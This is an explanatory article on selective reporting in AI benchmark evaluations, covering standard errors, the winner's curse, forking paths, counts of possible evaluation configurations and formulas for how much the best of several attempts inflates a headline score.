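# Selective reporting in AI evaluations: how far the best of many attempts inflates headline results, and whether p-value plots can show it

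## Why the best of many attempts is a biased measure

Selective reporting in AI evaluations means choosing which test results to publish based on how they came out, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Developers usually evaluate a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and they put one number, the headline result, first when they announce the results. Often they have done other runs as well. They can test the same model on the same items with a different prompt, with or without worked examples, with different sampling settings or tools, with a different program for extracting its answers, or with a different judge (the model or person that decides whether an output is correct). One full set of these choices is a configuration. Developers can also test several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Every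 run that a developer could have reported counts as an attempt, and readers seldom learn how many attempts there were.

The highest of many scores is too high on average, even when every run is conducted honestly and scored correctly. Researchers in psychology and genetics met this problem before AI developers did, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from those fields.

### From test items to an announcement

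Imagine a company that tests its model on 500 programming questions. With the company's usual prompt, the model would solve 70% of such questions in the long run, if there were an endless supply of them. Nobody can observe that 70%. The company has only its 500 questions, and another 500 of the same kind would have been a little easier or harder for this model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators treat benchmark questions as a random draw from a larger pool that nobody sees. The score then has a standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on one such draw and the long-run score. For right-or-wrong questions the formula is

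standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. With s = 0.70 and n = 500 it comes to about 2 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval, here roughly 66% to 74%. Intervals built like this contain the long-run score about 95 times in 100. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

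The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The model is also a source of chance. Language models pick each word partly at random, with the amount of randomness set by a parameter called temperature, so a model can solve a question in one run and fail it in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from which questions are drawn, and shows that the two variances add up to the total. Prediction noise persists even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable word, because of rounding and the way servers process requests in batches. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026),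 in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, temperature and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 was no steadier than the usual settings. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, reports that 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature 0, though flips in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

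Other measurements found less variation. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a set of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. This suggests that prediction noise is small, but it doesn't measure luck in the draw of questions, because all three runs used the same ones. Published error bars may also leave out much of the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

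### P-values when nothing is going on

Suppose that the company's model scores 75%, and that a rival's model has a published score of 70% on the same 500 questions. To test whether the lead is real, a statistician starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two models have the same long-run score. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a difference at least as large as the observed one. The statistician calculates it from the ratio of the difference to its standard error. Treating the two scores as separate measurements gives a standard error of 2.8 points, a ratio of 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.08. But both models answered the same questions, and models tend to get the same questions wrong, so comparing them question by question removes part of the noise. Wang's rule of thumb is that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of such a paired difference is about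 as large as that of one model's score. That is 2 points here, which makes the ratio 2.5 and the p-value about 0.01.

By convention, researchers call a result with a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant. The calculation assumes that the two models are equally good, so the p-value is not the probability that they are.

If the null hypothesis is true, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. By definition, a p-value of 0.05 or less then turns up 5% of the time, and one of 0.30 or less turns up 30% of the time. So 5% of p-values fall in any range of width 0.05, whether 0 to 0.05 or 0.50 to 0.55. Benchmark scores move in small steps, such as one question out of 500, so their p-values are only approximately evenly spread. Wang used this even spread to check pairs of models that differed only in the random seed of their training. On the benchmark HellaSwag, fewer pairs differed significantly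 than the null hypothesis predicts. On another benchmark more did, so there the seed had sometimes changed how good the model was.

### Twenty tests and one winner

So far the company has made one attempt. Suppose instead that it tried twenty prompts and that 75% was the best score among them.

Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, calculate the risk of a false alarm for a geneticist who tests twenty genes, none of which has any effect. Each test at the 0.05 level has a 95% chance of giving no false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms in all twenty is 0.95^20, or 0.36, so the chance of at least one is 64%. With a hundred tests it is over 99%. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false alarm in a family of tests the family-wise error rate. The simplest way to reduce it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides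 the threshold by the number of tests. For twenty tests the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the company's p-value of 0.01 no longer passes.

The company's chance of getting a false alarm it would announce is lower than 64%, because on average half of the false alarms would make the rival look better. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the company's favour is about 40%. They are not quite independent, since all twenty prompts are tested on the same 500 questions and compared with the same rival score, and that usually lowers the chance further. Twenty tests produce one false alarm on average, whether or not they are independent.

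Reporting the best of many prompts can produce a false claim to be ahead, and it also inflates the score itself. Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's worth. Each prompt's score is its long-run score plus some luck, which averages zero for a prompt chosen in advance. For the prompt that came top, the luck averages above zero, because good luck helps a prompt come top. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about public leaderboards, where each score is an unbiased estimate and the bias appears only when the scores are sorted. It estimates the bias for first place at 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks.

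Geneticists know the winner's curse from replication studies, where the effect of a gene variant is usually smaller than in the study that discovered it. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how it can arise when researchers rank many variants and look at the top ones, or when they report every variant that passes a strict threshold. AI developers select results in both ways when they rank models on leaderboards and when they announce only significant improvements.

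The winner's curse matters more when the candidates are close. If one prompt is twenty points better than the others, it will win regardless of luck, and its score will be about right. But luck mostly decides which one wins when all the prompts are within a point or two of each other. Xu and colleagues observe that leading models have bunched together like this while the number of entries has grown.

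### Forking paths

A developer can introduce the same bias with a single analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish researchers who fix their test before seeing the data from those who run many tests and report the best, known as fishing. They also describe a case in between, where a researcher runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. They think much published psychology is of this kind, and that the researchers are sincere when they reply that they did only one analysis. But running only one analysis doesn't make the p-value valid, because a p-value describes what would happen with other data and so depends on what the researcher would have done with that data.

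Suppose the company's single run gives 69%. An engineer reads through the failures, finds 25 correct programs that the answer parser rejected over stray formatting, and repairs the parser, which raises the score to 74%. The repair is reasonable. But if the first score had been 76%, probably nobody would have read the failures, and nobody has looked for wrong programs that the parser accepted. As a result, corrections happen mainly when they raise the score.

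*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many such forks, from the wording of prompts to retries and the choice of metric, and notes that the options multiply. Readers will not easily find these choices afterwards. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different personas, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions. Even so, 86% of the agents' reports passed an independent AI review of the methods, and 78% satisfied a majority of the human experts who read them.

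### Three meanings of "inflated"

Suppose the company's winning prompt would solve 72% of questions in the long run, against 70% for the usual prompt. The company announces 75% and a lead of five points. Critics who call this result inflated could mean three things.

They may mean that the score would fall on fresh data, meaning items of the same kind that played no part in choosing what to report. It would fall from 75% to about 72%. Those three points are selection inflation, the amount by which a selected score exceeds what the same model and configuration would score on average on fresh data. The other two points are a real improvement, and a developer who finds a better prompt by searching for one has done nothing wrong. Bjarnason and colleagues report a clear example of a real gain. One of their agents solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, averaged over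 ten runs each, and individual runs typically differed from those averages by only about a point. Choosing the higher temperature therefore makes that agent better. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question of which candidate looked best on the items used in the search from the question of how the outcome of such a search will perform on new items. Only the gap between the best candidate's score on the search items and the expected score on new ones is inflation in this sense.

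*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) divides the gap further, into "optimism" and "regret", in experiments that include eight configurations of one small language model. Optimism is the average amount by which the reported score exceeds the long-run score of the truly best candidate. Regret is the average amount by which the chosen candidate's long-run score falls short of that best one's. If the best of the company's twenty prompts would really solve 73%, and these figures are typical, the optimism is 2 points and the regret is 1, which add up to the 3 points of selection inflation.

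Critics may instead mean that the claim to beat the rival is unsupported. This can be true even without selection. In an example of Wang's, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so the second model has no reliable lead. The claim can also be unsupported because the two sides made different numbers of attempts. The company tried twenty prompts, while the rival's 70% may come from one. But the claim can be true even if the company's score is inflated. If the rival had scored 50%, the company would still be far ahead with a score three points lower.

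The complaint may instead be that the configuration is untypical of ordinary use. Customers who write their own prompts may get 70% from this model and never see the 72%. Fresh data can't settle this complaint, because the 72% is real for anyone who uses the winning prompt. The gap can be much wider. Another agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try, and 52.9% when a task counted as solved if any of five tries succeeded. The higher figure is right for a team that can check five candidate fixes and keep one that works, but badly misleading for someone who will take the first fix offered.

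### Selection and contamination

People often confuse selection with contamination, the leaking of test items into a model's training data. Suppose that 50 of the company's 500 questions had leaked and that the model had memorised the answers. It would get all 50 right instead of about 35, which would raise its score with the usual prompt from about 70% to about 73%. This gain doesn't depend on luck or repeated attempts, so it would appear in every run.

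Xu and colleagues stress that selection inflation persists even on private benchmarks, whose items developers have never seen, because it comes from noise in the scores. Keeping the test secret therefore protects against contamination but not against reporting the best of twenty runs. Either problem makes a score fall on fresh items, so the fall alone does not identify the cause. The average of all twenty attempts is more informative, if the developer releases it, because lucky and unlucky scores largely offset each other, while memorised answers raise the average as much as they raise the best score.

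## Counting the attempts that could lie behind a result

The company in the example knows that it tried twenty prompts, but a reader of its announcement sees only the 75%. The reader can still list the options that the company had and work out how many different attempts they allow. All these possible attempts, whether or not anyone made them, make up the search space. Two critics of air-pollution research have a simple formula for its size, which applies to AI evaluations with little change, though the resulting number is much harder to interpret than to calculate.

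### Counting in epidemiology

Young and Kindzierski (2019), in *Evaluation of a meta-analysis of air quality and heart attacks*, examined 34 papers on whether heart attacks become more common just after a rise in air pollution. An earlier team had pooled these papers in a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of other studies, and had found a link for every main pollutant except ozone. Young and Kindzierski suspected that some of the pooled results were the best of many. For each paper they counted the outcomes (such as heart attack or heart failure), the predictors (mainly pollutants), the time lags (the number of days between exposure and outcome) and the covariates (other variables, such as temperature or age, for which a statistical model can adjust). Then they multiplied:

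questions = outcomes × predictors × time lags

models = 2^(number of covariates)

search space = questions × models

An analyst can put each covariate into the model or leave it out, so every extra covariate doubles the number of possible models, and k covariates give 2^k models.

One of the papers, by Sullivan and colleagues, has 4 outcomes, 4 predictors and 3 lags, which makes 48 questions. Its 8 covariates allow 256 models for each question, or 12,288 possible analyses in total. That is also the median for the 34 papers. The middle half run from 2,496 to 58,368, and the full range is 240 to 4,587,520. None of the papers corrects for multiple testing.

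Covariates strongly affect these totals. A paper by Ye and colleagues covers 200 questions but has only 3 covariates, so its search space is 1,600. One by Pope and colleagues covers only 14 questions but has 13 covariates, so its search space is 114,688. An epidemiologist who measures more possible sources of bias therefore gets a larger count, which looks worse.

Young and Kindzierski call their counts lower bounds because the formula leaves out some of an analyst's options, such as whether to use the 24-hour average or the daily peak of pollution. But the formula also includes models that few would defend, such as one that adjusts for nothing. If 4 of Sullivan's 8 covariates had to be in every model, the search space would shrink to 48 × 16 = 768. In *Multiple Testing and Multiple Modeling Problems with Observational Studies*, Young and Kindzierski use a version of the formula without time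 lags and get a median of 9,568 for eight papers. Young declares in the 2019 paper that he had earlier received grants from the American Petroleum Institute for work in this area, though not for the paper itself. The 2019 paper lists the components of every count, so readers can at least check the multiplication.

### The choices in an AI evaluation

AI evaluations rarely have covariates, but researchers still have many other choices to make when running them. Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* has the fullest list of these choices so far, with 28 in six groups, from selecting the model to analysing the results. She wrote it for experiments that treat AI agents like the participants in a psychology study. The table below adapts it to benchmark tests.

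| Stage | Choice | Examples of options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Checkpoint | Any version saved during training |
| Model | Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed |
| Model | Budget | Limits on words, steps or time |
| Prompt | Wording | Phrasing, order of instructions |
| Prompt | Worked examples | None, three or ten, and which ones |
| Environment | Tools and memory | Web search, code execution, notes from earlier steps |
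| Test | Benchmark subset | All items, the hard ones, one language |
| Test | Runs per item | One, or several with an average |
| Scoring | Answer parser | Exact match, or lenient about formatting |
| Scoring | Refusals and crashes | Retry, drop, or count as wrong |
| Scoring | Judge | Which person or model, and with what instructions |
| Analysis | Metric | Success on one try, or on any of five |
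| Analysis | Exclusions | Which runs or items to leave out |

Leech and colleagues had covered some of the same material in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024). Several entries in their list belong in a search space, including the choice of a lucky random seed, a favourable benchmark subset or a favourable evaluation harness (the software that runs the test). But the list is more about misconduct and carelessness than about options, so it also has entries that do not belong there, such as training on test items. The paper also describes developers who put less effort into tuning a rival's model than their own. This affects the count because a claim to be ahead depends on two scores. If a developer can choose among three published or home-made scores for the rival, the number of possible comparisons triples.

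No list of the possible attempts is complete. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), an audit by researchers of their own AI evaluation, found four results that depended on choices they had never written down. These included the timeout after which they classified a slow model as unavailable and whether they defined a "stable" score by an absolute or a relative tolerance. Few outsiders would think to list either choice, and both could change a headline result without changing any model output. There is also no natural limit to the number of prompts that could be listed. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) calls the space of prompts infinite, and if so, any finite count depends on where the counter decided to stop.

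### Multiplying out an example

Suppose that a developer has 6 prompts, 3 sets of worked examples (one of them empty), 3 temperatures, 4 checkpoints, 3 tool setups and 2 answer parsers. The search space is

6 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,296.

Everything in this list is ordinary, and a small team could set it up in an afternoon. Allowing 5 random seeds and 2 judges would raise the total to 12,960, slightly more than Young and Kindzierski's median for air-pollution research. The resemblance would mean very little, because adding those two choices to the inventory is enough to produce it.

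Multiplying also assumes that every option works with every other. If one of the tool setups makes the model return its answers in a form that both parsers read identically, the choice of parser makes no difference for that setup, and the total falls from 1,296 to 1,080. Some attempts also take much less computation than others. A developer who keeps the model's outputs can apply the second parser to all of them in seconds, so the 1,296 configurations need only 648 sets of model runs. On a benchmark with 500 questions, those runs still require 324,000 answers.

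Vaccaro ran every configuration of one experiment, so the number of configurations is also the number of attempts. She tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number one has just seen. With 9 models, 3 system prompts, 3 distances between the number and a sensible answer, 3 ways of presenting the number, 5 questions and 2 rules for outliers, she had 2,430 configurations. On her index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The configurations scored from below zero, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1, so a researcher could have picked results to support almost any conclusion.

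But only 54 of the 2,430 configurations apply to a claim about one model and one question. The full set covers 45 combinations of 9 models and 5 questions, and it wouldn't be surprising if models differed or if some questions were easier to sway. A reader counting attempts should start from the exact claim and include only the options that would have left its wording unchanged. The developer of a new model can choose among checkpoints and still call the result by the model's name, but it can't swap in another company's model. Vaccaro thinks that ordinary benchmarks leave less room for choice than experiments like hers, because their test items and metrics are standardised.

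### Attempts that nobody made

Young and Kindzierski interpret large search spaces in two ways. In the 2019 paper, they write that large search spaces "suggest the use of a large number of statistical models", and in the other paper that the researcher "has an opportunity to select a result". Only the second follows from the count, because the 12,288 possible analyses don't show how many Sullivan and colleagues ran.

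Counts of tests that researchers did report are far smaller. *Multiplicity Eludes Peer Review*, a review of 100 papers on COVID-19, found that half of them included more than 34 tests and a fifth included more than 100. The true totals may be higher, because these counts leave out any tests that the researchers ran but did not report. Still, these are tests that researchers actually ran, and the median of 34 is far below 12,288, even allowing for the difference between the fields.

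The AI example has a similar gap. Few developers would run all 1,296 configurations. It is more natural to try the 6 prompts and keep the best one, then try the other 2 sets of worked examples with it and keep the best again, and so on through the list. That takes 6 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 16 attempts. The reported score is then the best of 16, and a reader who assumed it was the best of 1,296 would be far too suspicious.

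The other 1,280 configurations still matter. With different luck on the first step, the developer would have kept another prompt and explored other combinations, and could have finished at any of the 1,296. As with Gelman and Loken's forking paths, an attempt that nobody made can count against a result if a different early score would have led somebody to make it. If the developer had settled on one configuration before seeing any scores, the other 1,295 would not matter, even though the search space would be the same size.

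### Near-duplicates

Many configurations also give almost the same result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much each choice contributes to the variance of an average score. Three models judged 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement among judges about particular items added 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but its effect differed between judges, and those differences added 12.4%. Temperature contributed negligibly. In an evaluation like this one, trying three temperatures instead of one would triple the number of configurations but barely widen the range of results, while adding a single judge could widen it a lot.

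On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no judge, Messing found that four prompts gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. He excluded a fifth prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many responses that were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had scored those responses as wrong, the share of the variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. One broken prompt can therefore affect results far more than several sound ones. A developer looking for a high score would discard such a prompt, so the danger is greater when someone is choosing a prompt for a rival's model.

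Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, gives an unusually clear example of many configurations producing few distinct results. She had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard under eight sets of instructions: two sets of criteria, each with or without written reasoning before the verdict, and with or without a description of the task. Scores run from 0 to 100, and 50 means the two models are level. The four setups with reasoning had average scores between 53.0 and 53.9, and the four without it between 49.4 and 49.9. Someone choosing among the eight setups to get a high average score therefore has only about two distinct options.

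Her reruns complicate this count. Three runs of the unchanged default setup scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, a wider spread than among the averages of the four reasoning setups. Repeating a favourite setup would therefore have offered about as much scope for selection as rewriting the criteria, but a list of settings would not reveal that selection. On Arena-Hard's own scoring, the same three runs placed the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28.

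Whether two configurations count as duplicates also depends on what the developer plans to report. Changing the criteria moved Yorke's average by only half a point, but it changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 26.9% of the prompts, compared with 21.2% when she reran the default. Only about a quarter of the prompts had the same outcome in all 17 of her runs. A developer who wanted to show a few striking wins would therefore have found many more distinct options in her data than one who wanted a high average.

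### Hypotheses fixed in advance

Statisticians disagree about when the number of other tests should count against a result. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, accept that it may be defensible to make no formal correction when an analysis addresses one focused question. On that view, a researcher who set out to test one link and tested it need not correct for the thousands of other links that the same data could have been used to test.

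Young has had this argument with other epidemiologists. Koutros and colleagues, at the US National Cancer Institute, followed workers exposed to acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics and synthetic fibres, and reported signs of a link with deaths from lung cancer. Young objected that such studies involve a great many comparisons. Koutros and colleagues replied that they had hypothesised a link with lung cancer in advance. If so, their reply is a good defence of the lung cancer result, because the other causes of death they could have examined gave them no extra chances of finding this link. It is a weaker defence against the concern that they had flexibility within the lung cancer analysis, such as in how they grouped workers by exposure, unless they fixed those choices in advance too.

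A finding can also be wrong when its hypothesis was set in advance. Marsh and Kruchten (2023) reanalysed the study in *A reevaluation of selected mortality risks in the updated NCI/NIOSH acrylonitrile cohort* and disputed the lung cancer result. They adjusted indirectly for smoking and asbestos, which also cause lung cancer, and left out one plant whose workers might have been exposed to asbestos in local shipyards. Most of the estimated risks fell, and the evidence for a link became much weaker. A search space of 1 would not have prevented this problem, just as it would not stop a model from memorising leaked test items.

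An AI developer can make the same defence as Koutros and colleagues, but the defence needs evidence. A company that published its prompt, tools and scoring rules before testing can cite the publication date. If it says only that it used its standard setup, readers have to take its word for when the setup became standard.

### How to use a count

A count is most informative when it is very small. If an outside evaluator chose every setting in advance, ran the test once and had promised to publish the score, the search space is 1, and selection can't have inflated that score. Counts can also show that some kinds of research leave much more room for choice than others. Young, Kindzierski and colleagues (2021), in *Case Study*, applied much the same formula to nine randomised trials of soy protein and found a median of only 24, against the 10,000 or more they describe as typical of observational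 studies in environmental epidemiology. They still warned that multiple testing could have biased the trials' p-values. That warning is fair, because with 24 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%. But if both 24 and 12,288 lead to the same warning, the difference between them matters less than it seems.

The same is true of the company's claim to be ahead of its rival. The standard error of the lead is about 2 points, so with one attempt the lead must reach 3.9 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. With a Bonferroni correction, that threshold rises to 5.9 points for 16 attempts, 8.2 for 1,296 and 9.2 for 12,960. Miscounting 12,960 attempts as 1,296 changes the threshold by only a point, and the company's actual lead of 5 points meets only the threshold for one attempt. The reader mainly needs to find out whether there was one attempt or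 more than a handful.

These thresholds are stricter than necessary when the attempts resemble each other. Some statistical corrections allow for this, and *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* applies one to the choices researchers make when analysing data. The correction compares the smallest p-value with the smallest that the same analyses would tend to produce by chance. But it requires the data and the full list of analyses, and an outside reader of an AI announcement seldom has either.

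Such a reader does have the inventory, and can go through it line by line to see which choices the developer explained, which it left out, and which an outsider could have set on its behalf. The reader can then ask specific questions about the omissions, such as how many checkpoints the developer tested and whether it chose the parser before or after seeing the scores. Messing's results suggest asking about the judge first, if there is one, and about temperature last.

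## How much the best of many attempts overstates performance

How much a reader should discount a headline score picked from several attempts depends on the number of attempts, the standard error of each score, how similar the attempts are, and whether some were really better than others. The last of these is usually the hardest to find out.

### Ten equally good attempts

The false-alarm calculation for twenty genes works for any number k of independent tests at significance level α, if none of the differences is real:

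chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − α)^k.

With α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for 10 tests, passes 50% at 14 and reaches 75% at 27. This is also the chance that the smallest of the k p-values falls below α. But it doesn't show how much a false alarm adds to a score, which could be one point or six.

To find the size, suppose that k prompts are equally good, so that their scores differ only by luck, and that the luck follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best score lies below some value x only if all k scores do. If one score has a chance F(x) of lying below x, the best of k independent scores has a chance F(x)^k. Averaging over that distribution gives

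expected best score = long-run score + c × standard error,

where c depends only on k:

c = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx.

Here φ is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) gives c as 1.16 for five attempts and 1.54 for ten. The same integral gives c for other numbers of attempts.

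| Attempts (k) | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors (c) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,296 | 3.31 |

The excess grows quickly over the first few attempts and then very slowly. Mistaking 16 attempts for 1,296 would not quite double the estimated excess. The table includes a row for 27 attempts because Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard before one release. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses this as its reference case.

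GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 questions. If a model would get 85% of such questions right in the long run, the standard error of its score on a benchmark of that size is √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or 2.5 points. The best of ten independent attempts then exceeds the long-run score by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or about 3.9 points. The developer would announce 89% on average, although no prompt was better than any other.

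The bell curve is an approximation that makes the excess about a tenth of a point too large in this example. The error grows when there are few questions or when scores are near 100%, which they can't exceed. Viakhirev and colleagues compared the bell curve's predictions with the overstatement they measured when choosing among configurations of a language model and among small classifiers. The measured overstatement was typically 60% of the prediction with 16 test items in total, and 96% with 1,024. They also proved an upper limit on the overstatement that holds whatever the shape of the noise. For ten independent attempts with equal standard errors, the limit is 2.12 standard errors, or 5.4 points in the example.

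### Attempts scored on the same questions

Ten prompts tested on the same questions don't get independent scores, because the model often gets the same questions wrong with different prompts. If the 198 questions happen to be easier than usual for this model, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't widen the gap between the best score and the others.

Yang and Chen divide the noise in a score into parts that several models share and a part that belongs to one attempt alone. If any two attempts have scores with correlation ρ, the part belonging to one attempt has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) standard errors. Selection can only exploit that part, and the shared part averages zero, so

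selection inflation = c × standard error × √(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.7 the square root is 0.55, and the inflation in the example falls from 3.9 points to 2.1. With ρ = 1 the inflation is zero, because all ten scores are identical. Yang and Chen measured correlations among related models from about 0.4 to above 0.9, depending on the models, the benchmark and the method.

Anyone who has the results for each question can do this calculation without estimating ρ. Suppose that two attempts have the same accuracy s, and that on a fraction d of the n questions one is right and the other wrong. Then ρ = 1 − d/(2s(1 − s)), and the formula simplifies to

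selection inflation = c × √(d/(2n)).

In the example, ρ = 0.7 means that two prompts produce different results on about 15 of the 198 questions, compared with about 50 if the attempts were independent.

Scores from repeated runs of one configuration can be less correlated than people expect. Miller works through a case where the model's chance of solving a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Randomness in the model's answers then accounts for two thirds of the variance in the score, and the draw of questions accounts for one third. Two runs share only the draw of questions, so their scores have a correlation of one third, and picking the best of ten reruns inflates the score 82% as much as picking the best of ten independent attempts. Averaging four answers to each question in every run would halve that inflation. Reruns are much more correlated if the model nearly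 always solves a given question or nearly always fails it.

Correlation between attempts reduces the average inflation, but the luck they share remains in the reported score. The best of ten independent attempts falls below the long-run score only if all ten do, which happens about once in a thousand searches, but with ρ = 0.7 it happens about once in six. The 2.1 points are an average over many such searches, so subtracting them from one score doesn't recover the long-run score.

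Viakhirev and colleagues show how much the overstatement shrinks when all candidates answer the same questions. They chose among their eight language-model configurations using a budget of 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded its long-run score by 3.5 points on average. When each configuration answered 8 questions of its own, the excess was 21.4 points. Having an eighth as many questions per configuration accounts for a factor of about 2.8 in this sixfold difference, and most of the rest arises because some configurations get easier questions than others.

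### When selection is negligible

The table below keeps the long-run accuracy at 85% and varies the number of questions. All the figures are in percentage points.

| Questions | Standard error | Best of 10, independent | Best of 10, ρ = 0.7 | Best of 27, ρ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 198 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
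| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 14,042 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row is for a benchmark the size of MMLU. Even the best of 27 attempts would gain only a third of a point there, which hardly matters if a company claims a three-point lead. On 50 questions, choosing the best of ten similar prompts would be enough to produce a three-point lead. A benchmark would need about 3,600 questions to keep the inflation from ten attempts with ρ = 0.7 below half a point. At 50% accuracy, all these inflation figures would be 40% larger.

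Xu and colleagues' estimates for public leaderboards follow this pattern only loosely. They concern selection among competing models rather than among one developer's attempts, but the same arithmetic applies. They estimate that the top score is overstated by 3.1 and 3.9 points on two benchmarks with 50 tasks each, and by 0.5 and 0.1 points on two with 805 and 988 tasks. But the estimates for two customer-service benchmarks with 114 tasks each are 2.2 and 0.2 points. On the benchmark with the 0.2-point estimate, one model scores 98% and is clearly ahead of the others, so luck has little effect on which model ranks first.

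How much inflation matters depends on the size of the claimed improvement. Xu and colleagues estimate that the leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified are inflated by 0.9 points, which is trivial compared with a ten-point lead. But developers raised the top score 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

### Real gains mixed with luck

So far we have assumed that the prompts are equally good, but in practice some are better than others. Suppose the prompts' long-run scores vary around 85% with a standard deviation of t points, and the noise specific to each attempt has a standard deviation of u points. If both follow bell curves, the best of k scores exceeds the average prompt's long-run score by c × √(t² + u²) on average. A share t²/(t² + u²) of that excess comes from picking a better prompt, and the rest is selection inflation.

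In the example with ρ = 0.7, u is 1.4 points. If the ten prompts really differ by about a point (t = 1), the best score will be 2.6 points above the average prompt, of which 0.9 is real and 1.7 is luck. If they differ by about three points, the best score will be 5.1 points above, of which 4.2 is real and 0.9 is luck. The search with the larger gain is therefore less inflated, so a large gain from tuning is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

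Bajgar and colleagues measured how much of the best version's lead carries over to other data. They repeatedly trained a reading-comprehension model, picked the best version on one set of questions and scored it on another. When they varied the training settings, the versions differed in real quality, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83. Accuracy on the second set rose from 61.3% with a single version to 63.3% with the best of five and 63.5% with the best of twenty. These gains were real because the second set played no part in the choice. When they changed only the random seed, the correlation fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 for this model and an image classifier, so a version's lead on the first set poorly predicted its score on the second.

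A prompt-search experiment by Zhang and colleagues also allows a rough separation of luck from real gains. They used two search methods to find good prompts for 11 models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro. The top-scoring prompt averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and the method. Part of that gap is a real gain, because the reference value is close to a plain average over the shortlisted prompts and so leaves out most of the benefit of choosing a good one. They also chose the top prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, over ten random splits, and it then averaged 0.1 to 2.3 points above the reference. The two results differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four cases. That difference is a reasonable estimate of the luck, though slightly too high because half the questions are a worse guide to the best prompt. For one search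 method on maths, about 2.3 of the 3.1 points were real.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) points out that no unbiased estimator exists for the highest long-run score among several noisy candidates, such as the prompts a developer tries. Any method will give estimates that are too high or too low on average in some situations, and the best method depends on how the scores are distributed. A developer can get an unbiased score for its chosen prompt by testing it on fresh data, but another prompt may still be better.

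### The expected best score for a given number of tries

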